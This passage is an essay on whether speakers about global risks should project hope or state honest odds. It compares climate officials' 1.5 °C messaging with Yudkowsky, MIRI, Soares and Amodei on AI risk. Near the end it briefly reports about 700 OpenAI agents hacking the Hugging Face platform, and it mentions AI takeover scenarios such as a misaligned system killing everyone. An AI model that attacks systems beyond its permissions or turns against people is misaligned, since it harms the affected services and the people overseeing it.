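A speaker on AI could say, with invented numbers, "I think the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the leading companies wait for outside tests before they release stronger systems, and 20% if they don't." Listeners would learn how much difference the decision would make, and the speaker would not have to guess how many people the speech will persuade. The speech could change the companies' decision without making either number wrong, as long as it affected the risk in no other way. If it also brought new money into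 safety research, both numbers might be too high, and the speaker would have to give separate forecasts for different levels of funding.

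## The 1.5 °C climate target: public hope and private expectation

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, 195 governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5 °C. Officials kept saying for years that the lower limit was within reach, although by 2024 very few climate scientists expected the world to meet it. This is probably the closest precedent for projecting confidence about AI, because the danger was global, the speakers wanted to stop people from giving up, and the outcome is now known.

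### Figueres and the Paris Agreement

The Costa Rican diplomat Christiana Figueres took charge of the UN climate negotiations in 2010, six months after governments had failed to agree on a treaty in Copenhagen. At her first press conference, a journalist asked whether a global agreement would ever be possible, and she answered, "Not in my lifetime." In her TED talk *The Inside Story of the Paris Agreement* (2016), Figueres recalled that nobody, including her, believed in an agreement at the time. But her answer horrified her, and she decided to change her attitude and then everyone else's.

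Figueres spread optimism first among her staff, then among the countries' negotiators and then among a wider public, as she explains in *Why a mindset of stubborn optimism about the climate crisis is needed* (2024). The article opens with a saying it credits to Henry Ford, that whether you think you can or think you can't, you're usually right. James said much the same about his climber, but Figueres, unlike the climber, could not succeed through her own actions alone. She says in the talk that she had full responsibility and "absolutely no authority", because governments make their own decisions. So she injected optimism into the negotiations for six years, "no matter what the evidence to the contrary".

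Figueres credits this optimism with turning confrontation into collaboration, but her account gives at least as much weight to money. The first big change she noticed was that renewable energy was getting cheaper. Businesses, cities and investors then saw they could profit from it, and national governments came to see it as in their interest. Before the Paris summit, 189 countries submitted climate plans, each based on what suited that country.

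The Paris Agreement was also easier to accept than earlier proposals. *‘Incantatory’ governance* (Aykut, Morena and Foyer, 2020) describes how negotiators moved away from binding emission targets for rich countries. Under the new treaty, every country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and is expected to set a stricter target later, but it faces no sanctions for missing its target. The hopeful talks of 2015 therefore differed from the gloomy talks of 2009 in what countries had to accept, as well as in mood.

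Even so, belief probably helped produce the treaty. Negotiators who expect talks to collapse have little reason to make concessions, much as James's train passengers had no reason to stand up alone. The people Figueres was trying to persuade would themselves decide whether there was an agreement. But the temperature in 2100 depends on what billions of people burn, and she had no direct contact with most of them.

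### A treaty designed to change expectations

Laurence Tubiana, France's climate ambassador, wanted the treaty to work by changing what people believed. Five months before the summit, she said that "every actor" had to believe a low-carbon economy was the future, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the Paris climate deal must signal end of the carbon economy* (2015). Aykut and colleagues quote her as calling the agreement a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that brings people's rational expectations together.

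Investment, like a bank, can have two stable outcomes. A battery maker may build a large factory only if it expects carmakers to switch to electric cars, and carmakers will switch only if they expect cheap batteries. A government that persuades both to invest has done what Draghi did for bond investors. Tubiana, like Draghi, could explain the plan openly without spoiling it.

However, the helpful belief here is that clean technology will win, not that warming will stay below 1.5 °C. A carmaker can invest everything in electric cars while certain that the world will miss the target. So even if Tubiana was right, her argument is no reason to exaggerate the chance of meeting it.

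Before the summit, Ifri, a French research institute, said the plan's bet that expectations and behavior would reinforce each other "can be questioned". Aykut later warned that long-term goals can motivate people but also distract them from changes they need to make soon. In CLICCS (2021), published by the University of Hamburg's climate research cluster, he gives the example of more than 1,000 companies that had signed up to a UN campaign for net-zero emissions, many without making clear what that meant. With everyone talking about protecting the climate, he thought, people might judge the situation too favorably.

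### "Keep 1.5 alive"

The British government hosted the next major summit, in Glasgow in November 2021, with the declared aim of keeping 1.5 °C alive. At its close, the summit's president, Alok Sharma, told delegates they could say "with credibility" that they had kept the limit within reach. He added that the limit's pulse was weak and that it would survive only if countries kept their promises, turned them into rapid action and closed the "vast gap" that remained, as Africa Renewal reported.

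Projections at the time put warming above 1.5 °C. A climate correspondent interviewed for the World Economic Forum's *COP26* (2021) said that countries' 2030 targets would lead to about 2.4 °C of warming, and that their long-term promises, if kept, would lower this to 1.8 °C. Because governments had few policies to back these promises, the correspondent thought the realistic figure was closer to 2.7 °C. Niklas Höhne, a climate scientist at the NewClimate Institute, said in DW's *COP26* that even with all the new proposals, emissions in 2030 would be almost double what the 1.5 °C limit required.

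The best evidence of what scientists expected is a May 2024 Guardian survey of people who had worked on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The newspaper approached all 843 lead authors and review editors since 2018 whom it could contact, and 380 (45%) replied, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). Carrington (2024), who reported the survey, asked them how much warming above pre-industrial levels they expected by 2100. Almost 80% expected at least 2.5 °C, and almost half expected at least 3 °C. Only 6% thought the world would meet the 1.5 °C limit.

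The 6% is the share of scientists who expected the limit to be met, not the probability of meeting it. A scientist who saw a 30% chance of meeting it would still have named a higher temperature as their best guess, so the answers show that nearly all of them expected failure, but not how sure they were. More pessimistic scientists may also have been more likely to reply. But even if those who didn't reply were three times as likely to expect success as those who did, the overall share would be about 13%.

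The survey came two and a half years after Glasgow, so it cannot show what Sharma or anyone else privately believed there. But by 2024, anyone who used the slogan to mean that success was likely was contradicting almost all the experts who replied to the survey.

### From "within reach" to "impossible"

On October 22, 2025, 17 months after the survey, UN secretary-general António Guterres conceded to the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva that overshooting 1.5 °C was "now inevitable" (The Express Tribune, *Overshooting 1.5C climate target 'inevitable'*, 2025). Two weeks later, at a summit in Brazil, he called it "the hard truth" that "we have failed" (Guterres, *This COP must ignite a decade of acceleration and delivery*, 2025).

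UNEP, the UN's environment agency, kept calling the target possible for longer. Its 2025 report on the gap between what countries promise and what the limit requires still described staying below 1.5 °C as technically possible. Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report* says the same report gave only a 21% chance of this even if countries kept all their pledges, including their net-zero pledges. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* notes that in September 2026 UNEP first called staying below the limit impossible instead of unlikely.

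By then, the world had no realistic chance of meeting the target. Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, reports that from 2026 onward the world could emit only another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and stay within the limit. It emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so it would have to cut emissions steadily to zero by 2031.

UNEP's next gap report, in October 2026, set a new benchmark of warming that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the chance of that return at around 50%, and only if countries act drastically and immediately. They would have to cut emissions by 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but their current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from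 the air this century, equal to eight years of current emissions.

The table compares projections of warming by 2100. The first row uses the figures from Glasgow, and the next two come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). The last row takes its figure for policies from Rogelj (2026), who helped write the latest UNEP report, and its figure for pledges from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

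| Year of projection | If current policies continue | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

The 2021 figures may be based on different methods, and a change of method explains about a third of the fall between 2024 and 2025. But these figures give no evidence that projected warming has fallen since Sharma's speech.

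### How much the optimism achieved

The case for optimism looks better over a longer period. Before the Paris Agreement, scientists said the world could warm by as much as 5 °C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, says in the same article that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". UNEP credits the treaty with a "pivotal" role in lowering projected temperatures and spreading renewable energy, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but by 0.8% a year over the following decade.

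Comparing 5 °C with 2.8 °C exaggerates the improvement, because the first number was the worst that scientists thought might happen and the second is what UNEP expects from current policies. Some of the improvement would also have happened without any change of mood. Germany began guaranteeing generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, and Chinese manufacturers were already producing panels on a huge scale while Figueres was preparing for Paris. Subsidies created a market, and mass production then lowered costs, which attracted buyers whether or not they cared about the climate.

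According to UNEP's summary, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. This is also awkward for the self-fulfilling defense, because if people had to expect the boom before it could happen, at least some forecasters should have predicted it. The companies building the factories may have been more hopeful than the forecasters, but they could base their hope on subsidies and sales figures.

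The size of Figueres's contribution will remain a guess, because we cannot observe the same decade without her optimism. A reasonable guess is that optimism helped governments reach an agreement, which then strengthened some national policies and made investors a little more confident in clean energy. Hope may also have helped politicians pass the subsidies. But 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The hopeful message cannot explain this difference, because it was available in all of these countries.

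The optimism may have helped clean energy, but it did not keep warming below 1.5 °C. As with the straight response curve described earlier, public hope may have raised the chance of success, but never by enough to make a confident prediction accurate.

### Possible and likely

"1.5 °C is still possible" can mean that the laws of physics allow it, that governments could realistically achieve it, or that it will probably happen. In 2021 it was physically possible, but whether governments could realistically achieve it was debatable, and few informed people seem to have believed it would probably happen. A speaker who means only that it is physically possible is not lying. But few listeners would guess that the chance might be about one in five even if every country kept its word, which most have not done.

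Sharma's full statement is fairly honest, because he said how weak the target's pulse was and what had to happen next. These caveats did not undermine his message, which suggests that he was appealing for resolve rather than relying on delegates to take it as a forecast. The slogan alone is easier to misunderstand because it omits the caveats.

Figueres is harder to judge. In Scientific American's *Paris Climate Agreement Architects Make a Case for “Stubborn Optimism”* (2020), her former chief strategist, Tom Rivett-Carnac, explained that by this phrase they meant a strategy for changing the world, not a sunny belief that things would be fine. He summed it up as "We will not allow this to happen on our watch", which expresses resolve, though on behalf of a "we" that nobody controls. He also acknowledged that the necessary cuts, of more than 7% a year, were "barely imaginable". But in her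 2016 talk, Figueres said the world had gone from the impossible to the "now unstoppable". That was a forecast, and it was too strong, since President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement. She had, however, told the same audience that countries' pledges were not enough to stabilize the climate.

Scientists disagreed about how to talk about the limit. By 2023, James Hansen, formerly of NASA, was telling reporters that it was dead. Others stressed what governments can still do. On the day the October 2026 report came out, Anne Olhoff, one of its authors, said the world "can still attain the goals of the Paris Agreement" (Shah, 2026, *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap*). The same day, UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, published *Climate* (2026) under a headline that called the 1.5 °C goal "no longer viable".

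Both statements can be true, because the meaning of the goal has changed. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, says that it "must now be approached from above", which means exceeding the limit and then coming back down. People who remember Glasgow could easily think "still attainable" refers to the old promise. Rogelj also warns against mistaking the smaller gap between pledges for 2035 and the 1.5 °C benchmark for progress. The gap is now 16 billion tonnes, rather than the 25 billion it would have been on the old benchmark, only because UNEP had to switch to a benchmark that allows more warming.

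### What happened when the UN gave up the limit

Defenders of the slogan feared that admitting failure would make people stop trying. Guterres tried to prevent this in *Secretary-General's video message for the 2025 Emissions Gap Report* by saying that the overshoot was "no reason to surrender" but a reason to speed up. According to Common Dreams, the campaign group 350.org made the same argument in September 2026.

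Hare was more worried. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he says that UNEP describes the problem well but does a poor job of showing how to solve it. His institute accepts that the world will exceed 1.5 °C, but he objects that the September report mentions phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing, and neglects studies of how quickly countries could cut emissions. UNEP could have addressed these objections without offering false hope.

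There is hardly any evidence yet on whether the admission reduced trust or effort. Projected warming under countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C to 2.6 °C in the year after Guterres spoke, but Rogelj attributes the rise mainly to the United States' reversal of its climate policies. Disappointment over 1.5 °C is unlikely to explain that reversal, because Trump first announced the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, when the UN still treated the limit as achievable. The countries with most to lose did not give up either. Surangel Whipps Jr., president of the island nation of Palau, spoke of the "depth of emotion" among people who had fought for the limit, and then called for an unprecedented increase in political will.

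Trust may fall later, or it may fall only a little because the UN had warned for years that countries were doing too little. Officials who had promised success would have had more to explain than Sharma, who said only that the 1.5 °C target was still within reach.

### Damage by degrees

Climate campaigners can admit that they have missed a target and still give people a reason to work, because climate damage increases gradually. When the Guardian published its survey, Peter Cox of the University of Exeter said that climate change is already dangerous and that passing 2 °C would not mean "game over". Five years of emissions at the current rate add about 0.1 °C to peak warming, so avoiding those emissions does some good whether the peak would otherwise be 1.8 °C or 2.8 °C. Some losses, such as extinctions, are permanent, but there is nearly always more that can be saved.

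Some AI catastrophes would also vary in scale. If an engineered pathogen killed a million people, there would still be every reason to prevent a worse one. But if a misaligned system killed everyone, nobody would be left to set a new target. That possibility makes any optimism that helps more valuable, and it makes complacency far more dangerous.

Scientists measure temperatures and emissions every year, and those measurements eventually forced officials to abandon the slogan. No comparable measurement exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so an overconfident speaker could keep reassuring people until one happened.

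Confidence also affects investment differently for climate and AI. An investor who expects a low-carbon future may build wind farms, which help bring that future about. But one who believes that AI will turn out well is more likely to fund more powerful AI systems, which are the source of the danger, than safety research.

Someone can honestly say "every fraction of a degree matters" whatever they think the odds of meeting the target are. The nearest equivalent for AI is "every percentage point of risk matters", which is equally true whether success is likely or not. It may be harder to rally people with, because nobody can observe a one-point drop in the risk of catastrophe.

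## Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to project hope

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He thinks humanity will very probably fail to avert catastrophe and says so, whereas climate officials often sounded more hopeful than the experts were. According to a 2025 New York Times profile, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5% when they first met.

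Yudkowsky is open about his pessimism. Critics usually complain that this discourages people who would otherwise help, making the pessimism partly self-fulfilling. If they are right, his honesty lowers humanity's chances, and an insincere optimist might do more good.

### What was a joke and what was not

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced online that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. At the end of the post, an imagined reader asks whether this is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

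*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" a joke. A colleague at MIRI explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky approved, that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its researchers did not have to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five of them had estimated the risk in a survey a year earlier, and their answers ranged from 66% to 98%. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI safety, wrote one of the best-known replies, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, in which he recalls hearing Yudkowsky say basically the same things on other days of the year.

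Yudkowsky used the joke to leave an easy way out for readers who might do something foolish if they believed him. But it left some people unsure what he thought, as did his remark that doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Some readers took the remark to mean that the chance was too small to estimate, while others could not tell whether he meant 0.1% or something thousands of times smaller. In a discussion of a later MIRI strategy update, one reader called the 2022 post misrepresentative, and another replied that it was needlessly confusing but not dishonest. The second reader seems right, since Yudkowsky believed the post's main message and the joke barely disguised it.

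### Measuring success in log odds

Yudkowsky gave "dignity" an exact meaning. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds exactly one to the log odds. Yudkowsky counts a project that doubles humanity's odds as one "bit" of dignity.

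| Chance of survival | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1 to 99 to about 2 to 99, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, which takes the odds from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The two gains therefore count equally as dignity, even though the second saves about 17 times as many lives in expectation.

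The scale is meant to help with motivation. Someone who thinks survival has a 0.1% chance may see that years of work would add only a tenth of a percentage point, and give up. On the log-odds scale the same work is a clear success, and ten such successes would raise the chance to just over 50%. Yudkowsky admits that this is how the scale works but tells readers not to get their hopes up, because he expects only a few successes.

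As one reader of the post explained, people who cannot keep working for a goal they expect to miss can change either their belief about the odds or their goal. Changing the belief is more dangerous because people build other beliefs on it, so a false one leads to bad predictions and silly decisions. Soldiers in a hopeless battle don't need to believe that a miracle will save them if they have resolved to fight to the last breath. Yudkowsky recommends changing the goal, whereas defenders of self-fulfilling optimism recommend changing the belief, at least for the audience.

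A new goal can mislead people too. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. Plan A would raise it to 2%. Plan B is equally likely to raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.1%, which makes the overall chance about 5%. Plan B is clearly better for anyone who wants humanity to survive. But someone who averaged the log odds of its two outcomes would find that it adds almost nothing, while Plan A adds a full bit. The log-odds scale works only for people who calculate the overall chance of survival before converting it.

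### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky also warns against planning around what he calls comfortable improbabilities. A person with a plan may reason that everyone will die if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. He objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that a training method will work, that rival companies will wait for it and that governments will require it. If each has an independent 20% chance, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three will come true, so the researcher is preparing for a world that will almost certainly not exist.

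People who do this also take money and talent away from other work and become less able to notice unexpected opportunities. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than he expects and people who had kept track of their real situation were ready to use it. The people he warns about resemble the climber who could wait for a rescue team but is so confident of making the leap that he jumps.

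Yudkowsky also rejects lying to keep people calm or attract resources. If good people lied, he says, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could not coordinate even with one another. And if real hope appeared later, they would have to ask for help from people they had already misled. This second problem cancelled the gain from the confident speech in the earlier example.

Yudkowsky grants that there might be something to discuss if a lie would really save the world, but he doesn't believe that any would. One reader replied that any unethical plan that improved the odds even slightly would be worth adopting. Another answered that when people estimate such small improvements, they often get even the direction wrong. This is a good reason to distrust such estimates when they seem to justify lying.

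### Working without much hope

The most popular comment on the post, by a user called AI_WAIFU, objected that whatever the odds, making dignity the goal amounts emotionally to giving up. AI_WAIFU doubted they would work nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted to live in. If humanity did survive, they also didn't want to remember having aimed for anything less. The objection is powerful because Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of survival. Effort helps improve those odds, so if talk of dignity makes people try less hard, it reduces dignity.

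Yudkowsky himself provides some evidence for this. He said he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He attributed the change to exhaustion rather than despair, since he had deliberately worn himself out while he thought extra effort would make the most difference. That was reasonable because, as the table shows, doubling the odds adds most to the chance of survival when that chance is in the middle of the scale.

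Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's grim premises for the sake of argument, and the aim of maximizing the log odds, but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. An internet search for it brings up articles about terminally ill patients who end their own lives. He prefers "playing to your outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will lose by playing cautiously, so a good player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them were coming. Such players know they will probably lose but keep looking for a way to win until the game ends.

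On this view, hope is something to enjoy and work toward, and it doesn't require raising one's estimate of the chance of success. Ladish says that thinking about a glorious future gets him out of bed in the morning while he still looks "the hard grim probabilities in the face". Similarly, Price's walkers on the narrow plank often got across without believing they would.

Ladish admits that playing to one's outs sounds dangerously close to relying on a comfortable improbability. He answers that some things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably go wrong. The example of the three 20% chances shows that he is right. A researcher who raises the first from 20% to 40% doubles the overall chance, from 0.8% to 1.6%, without assuming anything about the other two. It would be a mistake to make plans that only make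 sense if all three come true. Ladish adds that people who can see no outs should search for some rather than settle for the plan that comes closest.

A commenter on Ladish's post worried that the slogan gave only "the illusion of having a strategy" and that people liked it because it was less depressing, not because it led them to do anything useful. The same could be true of Yudkowsky's talk of dignity. A MIRI colleague of his sensibly said that people differ and should try both attitudes. Yudkowsky's attitude guards against losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU's against losing motivation.

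### Disagreeing about the odds and disagreeing about morale

In a discussion of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, one commenter wrote that people would perform significantly better with a more positive attitude, even if every dire prediction were correct. The commenter argued that societies have often faced threats to their existence, and that the attitude that works best is to face the brutal facts while staying hopeful, passionate and creative.

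This seems plausible, but the history is hard to interpret. Societies that stayed hopeful and perished left fewer people to record it, and those that survived may have been hopeful because their position was better. Even if the commenter is right, an attitude that includes facing the brutal facts doesn't require anyone to hide them.

The same commenter also thought that the situation was less hopeless than Yudkowsky believed. That is a separate claim about the odds, and it needs different evidence. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update made a good case for it by pointing out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. Alignment might likewise look impossible until someone has the right idea. If so, Yudkowsky puts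 the odds of success too low, whatever effect that has on morale.

Mixing up the two disputes leads to bad arguments on both sides, such as rejecting a forecast because it is depressing, or expressing it in the most depressing words available because it is accurate. Ladish and Yudkowsky could agree on a 1% chance and still disagree about whether to talk of dignity or outs. The self-fulfilling defense relies on raising people's estimates of the odds to improve their morale, but Ladish shows that a speaker can try to improve their morale directly.

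If better morale leads to more work and the work helps, an accurate forecast has to account for that. But Yudkowsky puts the odds of success so low that even a large improvement in morale would leave failure the likely outcome.

### MIRI turns to the public

For most of its history, MIRI did research and spoke mainly to technical audiences. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication first. MIRI wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its researchers had lost hope of solving alignment in time, but that the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction better than expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even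 less likely to work. It called the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier.

So the pessimists kept working and raised their estimate when they got good news, which a person who had given up would have had no reason to do. But their pessimism was also risky. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had predicted that in the end nobody would listen to people who understood the danger. If he and his colleagues had acted on that prediction, they would never have found out that many people would listen. Their low expectations of the public may already have delayed the change of strategy by years. This fits Haggstrom's view that pessimism about collective decisions does more harm than pessimism about technical research.

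The problem is more serious for an organization that wants an international agreement, because the two-level response curve described earlier may apply. Announcing that governments will never cooperate could help keep them at the lower level. MIRI can avoid this without exaggerating by saying that an agreement would work if governments joined it, and leaving open whether they will.

MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. First, many people at other organizations privately agree with MIRI but water down the message in public, so hardly anyone states it candidly. Second, audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI considers the third reason probably the most important. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it thinks governments will do something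 so drastic only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death.

All three reasons are about what works. In the mission update, MIRI adds only that honesty "tends to be a good default". MIRI therefore disagrees with the confident optimist mainly about how audiences behave, and could in principle be wrong. The third reason is somewhat weakened by the message tests described earlier, in which extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. But those tests measured support for much milder policies than a worldwide shutdown, and someone who wants a shutdown can hardly explain why without mentioning extinction. MIRI admits it has trouble measuring how well its interviews and articles work.

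MIRI's candor also puts its credibility at risk. A reader of the update worried that if researchers made visible progress on alignment, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, people should trust it less. Forecasts are useful partly because they can discredit the forecaster, but "we will solve this" is hard to prove wrong because it gives no date or probability.

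### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies will probably build AI far more intelligent than any human, that current methods give people very little control over its aims, and that most of the aims it might have would leave no room for humanity. In an interview with both men for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky accepted that the message might put some people off. He answered that sooner or later somebody had to describe the situation truthfully and find out how people would react.

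The title is a conditional forecast, though it sounds like a prophecy of doom. It states what will happen if someone builds such a system and leaves open whether anyone will. Boeken and colleagues recommend this kind of forecast. If governments banned superintelligent AI because of the book, that would not refute the forecast. The title also makes clear what readers should do, which the 2022 post hardly did.

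The authors answer the charge of pessimism in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website. They say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They also believe that humanity can stop in time, and that it could build superintelligent AI safely if it had much longer to prepare. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks they are gloomy by temperament, but it does not show that they are right about AI.

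They add that nobody can estimate the danger by counting hopeful stories against frightening ones. Someone could invent hundreds of stories in which exactly eight whales are alive in two hundred years and all of them are purple, but that outcome would still be extremely unlikely because it is so specific and nobody is steering toward it. They think a good future with superintelligent AI is specific in the same way. The comparison is weaker on steering, because thousands of people are trying to steer AI toward good outcomes, and the dispute is whether they can. The authors also say that even someone who thought the chances of catastrophe were fifty-fifty should support strong international action, so readers need not share their estimate to accept their policy.

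### Soares's case for courage

About two and a half months before the book came out, Soares urged other people who worry about AI to speak as bluntly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger worry, which was that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years.

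Soares thinks listeners notice whether a speaker is ashamed of a belief, and that they take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. This is oddly close to the self-fulfilling defense, since it recommends a confident manner for its effect on the audience, though Soares believes what he is saying. But a critic pointed out that it is usually a mistake to treat something as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, and a speaker who does so may claim more agreement than exists.

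His evidence is encouraging but thin. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about endorsing the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they wrote to replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book in private. Seven people are too few to show much, and praising a book is easier than voting for a law.

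Soares acknowledges that such evidence is hard to interpret. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction. The California bill mostly required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports, and the veto is consistent with both explanations. The endorsements later surprised the drafter, who still cautioned that a blunt message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

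### Whether grim speech paralyzes people

If grim speech reliably paralyzed people, the speakers should have been among the first to stop trying. Soares told a podcast in October 2026 that humanity probably has less than a decade left. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has stopped saving for retirement, but he also said, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality. I don't think it's inevitable." He believes that effort matters even though his credence in success is below 50%, as an honest pessimist can.

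But Soares is not a typical listener. People who lose hope and leave the field don't give interviews about it. One reader wrote that the 2022 post had made them cry, and others asked for help coping with the belief that humanity is doomed. A critic discussing MIRI's 2024 update predicted that the new strategy would fail politically and only discourage people from doing technical research. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers it put off.

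The political part of that prediction looks too gloomy so far. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post for the book's first anniversary, say that it became an instant bestseller and that a member of Congress, Brad Sherman, held it up in the chamber in January. They also gave away 1,000 e-books of it "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The book has drawn attention, but governments have not agreed to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

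Gioino reports that Soares's warnings have also reached a wider audience since September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop listening when they hear about extinction.

It doesn't show that MIRI's bluntness won these people over, though. The wider audience came after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Many people have also worried about losing their jobs to AI rather than about extinction. Opinion polls can't separate these causes. A single poll can't show whether opinion changed after the book came out, and nobody can compare Americans with an otherwise identical public that never heard of Yudkowsky.

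Polls about concern would be even weaker evidence of paralysis, because a person can be very worried and do nothing. To test whether grim forecasts paralyze people, researchers would have to randomly choose who hears one, as in the messaging experiments described earlier, and then record whether participants give money, contact their representatives or apply for jobs in AI safety. They should also test the same forecast with and without actions listeners can take. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that the September warning left out such actions. If people freeze only when a forecast comes without a plan, a pessimist can solve the problem by adding one, without giving more hopeful odds.

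## Dario Amodei in 2026: doom as a self-fulfilling belief, and whether AI can be slowed

Dario Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could destroy humanity, but he is much more hopeful and runs a company that builds it. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. He asks readers to imagine 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. These workers might turn on people, help terrorists make biological weapons or help a dictator seize power.

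Before he describes these risks, Amodei asks people to avoid "doomerism" and calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He thinks humanity can overcome the risks if it acts "decisively and carefully", and adds, "I would even say our odds are good." He ends by saying "we can win", because humanity has a way of finding the strength it needs, "seemingly at the last minute".

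The same essay says that nobody can slow AI down very much. This belief in inevitability, like the belief in doom, may be self-fulfilling. Eight months later, Amodei called for a slowdown.

### How a belief can be both false and self-fulfilling

Amodei can coherently describe the belief that doom is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. Suppose everyone decided that doom was inevitable and stopped working on safety, and an AI system then killed them. Doom would have come true, but it would not have been inevitable, because they could have kept working. His description also fits Merton's strict definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires the belief to start out false.

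He offers no evidence that belief in doom is self-fulfilling, and says more about another harm of grim talk. He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the loudest in 2023 and 2024. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures, and the backlash left the issue polarized.

People give up only if they believe a prophecy of doom, whereas a backlash comes from people who don't believe it. More hopeful forecasts might help the first group, but they could also provoke a backlash if they sounded like hype. Amodei seems to see this. He says in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful "for basically the same reasons" as prophecies of doom, which counts against the self-fulfilling defense.

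### What Amodei's odds can show

Amodei gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay, but at an Axios event in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. In the essay he denies that general arguments show misalignment is inevitable "or even probable", and he sees "a good chance" that safety research will produce results in time.

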